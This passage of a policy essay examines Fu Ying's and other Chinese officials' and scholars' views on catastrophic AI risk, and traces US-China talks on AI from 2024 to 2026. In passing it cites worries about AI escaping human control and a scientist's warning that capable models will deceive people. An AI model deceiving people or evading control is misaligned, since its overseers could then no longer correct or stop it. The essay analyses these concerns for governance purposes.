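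The remark about machines is harder to confirm because it does not appear in her notes. She may have made it in reply to Kissinger, which would explain why it is not in her prepared speech. In the notes, she did ask whether China and the United States would face the technology together or use it to hurt each other, so she already had the idea in 2019. The evidence for the wording is her own memory, more than five years later.

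### Testing the argument

Fu did not set out her argument formally, but it seems to rest on four premises:

1. Machines could gain the upper hand over people.
2. Rivalry between countries makes this more likely.
3. Cooperation between China and the United States would be enough to prevent it.
4. American restrictions are the main obstacle to that cooperation.

Fu never explained how machines would win. They might pursue aims of their own, or armies might hand them so many decisions that nobody could step in. In 2019 she had called superintelligent AI a distant prospect, so she meant either a remote danger or one from AI short of superintelligence.

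More people in both countries have since taken the possibility seriously. In April 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance joined two Western academics, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, to warn of existential risk at a meeting on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua's I-AIIG, 2026). This partly supports Fu's claim in Paris that Chinese scientists and their foreign peers broadly agree about safety, but four speakers who accepted the same invitation are weak evidence of what most scientists think.

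The claim about rivalry is the strongest of the four, because mutual fear gives both governments a reason to neglect safety. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, credits the absence of nuclear war to what Washington and Moscow learned about each other's intentions and forces. Kahl acknowledged, of his own proposals, that this kind of knowledge is harder to get about AI. But Fu's account is incomplete, because companies race too, and American developers would still compete with one another if the two governments became friends.

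The Chinese version of Fu Ying's remark, "should be possible", leaves room for cooperation not being enough, but the version with "always" does not. Governments can agree to test models, report accidents and slow down, but engineers would still have to work out how to make a very capable system do what its makers intend. This is the alignment problem, which was on the agenda when the Brookings and Tsinghua CISS teams met in February 2026, after more than six years of talks. Friendly governments could also build an unsafe system together. Cooperation is still worth wanting because it might allow more time to solve the problem and let more people check a proposed solution. According to Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026), the need for stronger international coordination was also a central theme of the second edition of Bengio's report.

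Fu's last and most political premise was that years of American efforts to block China's technology had poisoned the atmosphere. She did not mention any obstacle on China's side. On 12 February she told French journalists that the United States insisted on strategic competition while China preferred cooperation, according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). Some evidence from that week supports her complaint about Washington. The United States refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which 60 others accepted (Torchio, *The Paris Summit*, 2025). But Britain also refused, so the reluctance went beyond the US-China dispute.

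Defenders of export controls would dispute the premise. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. Some defenders add that a secure American lead gives developers time to work on safety without fear of China overtaking them, and that Beijing will bargain more seriously if it has something to gain. The first argument holds only if American companies use their lead to work on safety, which competition among them makes doubtful. The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to conceal how much computing power they have, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

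Even so, the record does not show that the controls prevent cooperation. The official AI talks of May 2024 and the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons that November both came while the controls were in force. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. Over the previous year, both had used trade measures against each other. China suspended its own export controls on critical minerals and rare earths as part of a tariff truce in late 2025, according to a ShanghaiTech University strategy note (2026). Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), thought each government had come to recognise the harm the other could do. If she is right, restrictions on both sides helped produce the truce.

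A more immediate danger may also have made official talks look worthwhile. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) supported putting AI on the leaders' agenda because new models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Restrictions probably make cooperation harder, but Fu has not shown that they are the main obstacle.

### The essay on Kissinger's book

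Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, published in the journal *Horizons*, mostly discusses *The Age of AI*, by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The essay is undated. It mentions events of September 2025, but other passages seem to come from 2023, including one that uses "more recently" for a White House meeting in May 2023. When Fu complains that the "sitting" American administration shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with China, she could therefore mean Biden's or Trump's. The essay is weak evidence of how her views changed after Paris.

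Many of its gravest warnings come from the book. Kissinger and his co-authors feared that AI might reach conclusions people could not follow, and that combining it with nuclear or cyber weapons could make a war more likely to escalate. They wanted the two countries to discuss their red lines, and thought neither should start a technological war. Fu also reported the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's belief that AI might eventually control people, but did not say whether she shared it.

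Fu herself wrote that machines becoming partners or even competitors was "no longer science fiction", which was a change from 2019. She also said that Chinese rules aimed to prevent abuse of AI in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields, a kind of catastrophic misuse that her first essays did not mention. She discussed the Brookings dialogue in more specific terms than in 2020, naming nuclear power plants and large dams as targets that AI weapons should not attack.

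Her remedy had hardly changed. She repeated almost word for word her 2019 statement that neither country could monopolise technological progress, and again blamed American policy for the lack of cooperation. She criticised the book for relying on Western history, neglecting developing countries and offering few concrete solutions. The last criticism also applies to her essay, which does not propose a way to test whether people can still correct or stop an advanced system.

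Fu appears to have made no major statement on AI in 2026. Her colleague Xiao Qian argued for dialogue in *Foreign Policy* that September, with more modest aims than Fu had set out in Paris. Xiao accepted that talks could not end strategic competition, but thought they could help the two countries manage shared risks and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis.

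## What other Chinese leaders, diplomats and policy scholars say

Fu no longer holds government office, so her warnings don't commit the Chinese government to anything. Serving officials have said since at least 2023 that people must keep control of AI, usually in a sentence or two. Scholars at her centre have gone into much more detail about what might go wrong and what the Chinese and US governments could do about it.

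### What the officials fear

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave one of the bluntest official warnings at a Security Council briefing in July 2023. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes him at length in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of such statements. Zhang feared that AI might become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted countries to evaluate systems throughout their life cycle, prevent "autonomous machine killing", and make sure that people could press a stop button at critical moments. That is a more specific demand than anything Fu said in Paris. His image of the horse also attributes the danger to the technology itself rather than to relations between states.

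Ding Xuexiang is closer to Fu on the cause of AI risk. In *Davos 2025*, his prepared speech to the World Economic Forum, Ding (2025) mentioned AI three times, as a source of growth and as something poorer countries lack, but named no danger from it. He was more worried when he answered a question afterwards, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He said that a driver would not feel safe accelerating without working brakes, and that "disorderly competition" between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. His remedy was rules made through the United Nations, which he credited with managing nuclear safety and biosecurity. Fu also blamed rivalry three weeks later, but looked mainly to China and the United States to fix it.

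Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with a speech that made four points, one of them about risk. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Near the end he said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

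MIRI presents the line as a warning that AI could escape human control, which slightly overstates it. Its quotation joins the start of one sentence, about AI's "staggering speed", to the end of the next, which makes speed seem to be Xi's reason for fearing loss of control. In the full text, he does not say what would cause loss of control. Arcesati also pointed out that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. She found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned systems the way foreign safety researchers do.

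A month later, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, repeated Xi's four points in the same order in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026). He added the hazard that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and objected to a few countries or companies monopolising AI resources. His remedies were Chinese regulation, joint efforts against misuse, and the United Nations.

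Rough word counts of the English texts show that little of this discussion concerns catastrophic risk. The figures in the third column err on the high side because they include general remarks about human control, malicious use and dangerous competition.

| Speaker | Risk of any kind | Catastrophic risk | AI development and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, prepared speech | None | None | Under 10% |
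| Ding, official summary of his answer | Just over half | At most a quarter | Nearly 40% |
| Xi | About 14% | About 4% | Nearly 40% |
| Sun Xiaobo | About 13% | About 5% | Over 20% |

Much of the rest of Xi's and Sun's speeches concerns culture, global governance and ceremony. Xi gave figures for his offers to developing countries, including 5,000 training opportunities over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but not for the safety measures. He also did not say who would test a model or stop its release.

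Word counts are a crude measure, because a president opening an AI conference will talk mostly about growth, and one sentence from Xi can influence Chinese officials more than a scholar's book. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalled that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Compared with that, giving safety one point in four is a change.

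### What the scholars add

Xiao Qian wrote in April 2025 that China and the United States should address the "existential risks of AI". Her essays of May and September 2026 do not use the phrase, but are more useful because she names specific risks. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) worried about cyberattacks and about biological misuse, where small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

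She also described how a government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for an attack and retaliate. Fu left out this mechanism, which resembles the crises in Sisson's framework. Distrust makes such a malfunction much more dangerous, even though it doesn't cause it. This is a better argument for dialogue than the general claim that rivalry helps machines win, because it identifies a mistaken retaliation that a phone call could prevent.

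Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposed different measures for different kinds of risk. To counter misuse, the two governments could agree on infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations they consider unacceptable. To address malfunctions, a joint technical group could meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents. She wanted relevant agencies to name emergency contacts first and build a fuller crisis system later. She noted that governments hold the authority but much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, so an official who answers an emergency call may not understand what has gone wrong.

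Xiao criticised Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding its sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks it said it wanted. In Paris, Fu criticised only the American side.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he listed loss of control over advanced systems, models that nobody can fully interpret, biological risks and terrorist misuse as dangers. He was most specific about nuclear weapons. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic, so he proposed dividing those systems into separate steps and agreeing on red lines. The governments might, for example, let AI sort satellite images but not recommend a launch. Sun also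 wanted Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control.

Lu Chuanying, the scholar who doubted in January 2025 that current methods would lead to AGI, compares the American and Chinese approaches to it in his essay for the June 2026 CISS report by Xiao and colleagues. He describes an American "model-centric path", in which a few companies push for ever more capable models. He thinks this concentrates computing power and data, worsens security concerns, and could lock the country into one technical approach. China, he argues, spreads AI through industry and public services, which is steadier but harder to coordinate. He therefore attributes the danger to institutions, and his remedy is for the state to coordinate investment and keep several technical routes open.

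Lu says more than Fu about AGI, but less than Xiao or Sun about how it might do harm. His claim that China's path offers more "controllability" is doubtful, because a system built into factories, hospitals and city government may be harder to switch off than one in a laboratory. His description also doesn't fit all Chinese companies. Xiao reported that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another leading developer, had recently discussed AGI in public.

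Fu has also moved towards this vocabulary. The AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, which seems to have been her main public remark on AI that year. The article also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supported exchanges on testing and incidents but said that China would not be "folded passively" into risk frameworks that Washington had defined alone.

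### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The first Track I dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and American analysts generally describe it as a failure. According to Singer, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. This helps explain why Hass called the meeting "shambolic". Singer is an outside analyst, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently. Sun Chenghao called it a "cautious but meaningful step".

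In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing this, though the order of events alone does not prove that. The agreement was the first limit on AI that the two presidents had accepted, but it was narrow. It does not stop either country from using AI for early warning or to advise commanders, the uses that Sun wants to examine step by step.

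Official talks then stopped for about two years. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, but the Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

The first session was part of trade talks in the United States in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was an odd setting for discussing catastrophic risk, because covering AI safety and tariffs in the same talks makes it easier for either government to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. Both countries accepted the arrangement, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's motives in particular.

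Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The channel is close to what Xiao had proposed weeks earlier and Qi Haotian in June. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the dialogue on 28 September but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI.

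Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. No public report of a separate November round of talks seems to have appeared by early December.

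The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the principle now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent said at one point that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone that fires on a patrol boat without human involvement would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

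The Chinese account is even vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports for Xinhua that Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement. Until Beijing confirms one, Bessent's interview is weak evidence of what China has promised.

### Concern or bargaining?

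Sceptics suspect that Beijing talks about safety to loosen export controls and win influence abroad. Singer's account of Geneva supports them, as does Xi's speech, in which the paragraph on human control ends by opposing the "overstretching" of national security, a phrase Chinese officials often use against American technology restrictions. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls, although its analysts were discussing the whole relationship rather than AI.

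There is also evidence that China is seeking influence. Xi used his speech to celebrate the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had just established in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, described the organization in the DigiChina forum as a way of pushing developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thought open-source models gave China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on it.

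The best evidence of real concern comes from statements and work that were not aimed mainly at Washington. Xi had already warned about loss of control in a discussion of future technologies at a Politburo study session in January 2026, where no one had the power to lift American export controls. Singer reported that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety network, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. The worry also predates the chip controls of 2022, since Fu called AI a threat to mankind in 2018.

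Xiaomeng Lu's explanation for the recent change fits both readings. While Chinese models lagged, she wrote, Beijing treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem. Now that they are close to the frontier, China has more to fear from them and more to gain from looking responsible to foreign customers. Both motives are most likely at work. American motives are mixed as well. Former US officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

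Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence of the Chinese government's sincerity about AI risk than more speeches, because a cynical government would give much the same speeches. The clearest evidence would be if Chinese regulators held back a powerful open-source model because it failed a safety test, even though China lost foreign users as a result. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release. But Arcesati thinks new limits on Chinese models might reflect a fear of leaking technology, so the details of any restriction would matter. A rule that kept a model from foreigners but let Chinese companies use it freely would look like an attempt to protect secrets.

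Another test is whether Beijing would use the incident channel to report an accident in a Chinese laboratory that Washington would not otherwise have discovered. Doing so would mean accepting embarrassment for the sake of safety. The sceptics' case would be stronger if China offered to test its models only in return for chips, a bargain that Singer thinks Washington should reject.

Xiao had advised against new restrictions just before a round of talks. The US Commerce Department still tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi asked Trump for coordination on AI risks anyway. Xi had little to lose by asking again, so his request is weak evidence of sincerity, but it adds to the evidence that export controls need not prevent talks.
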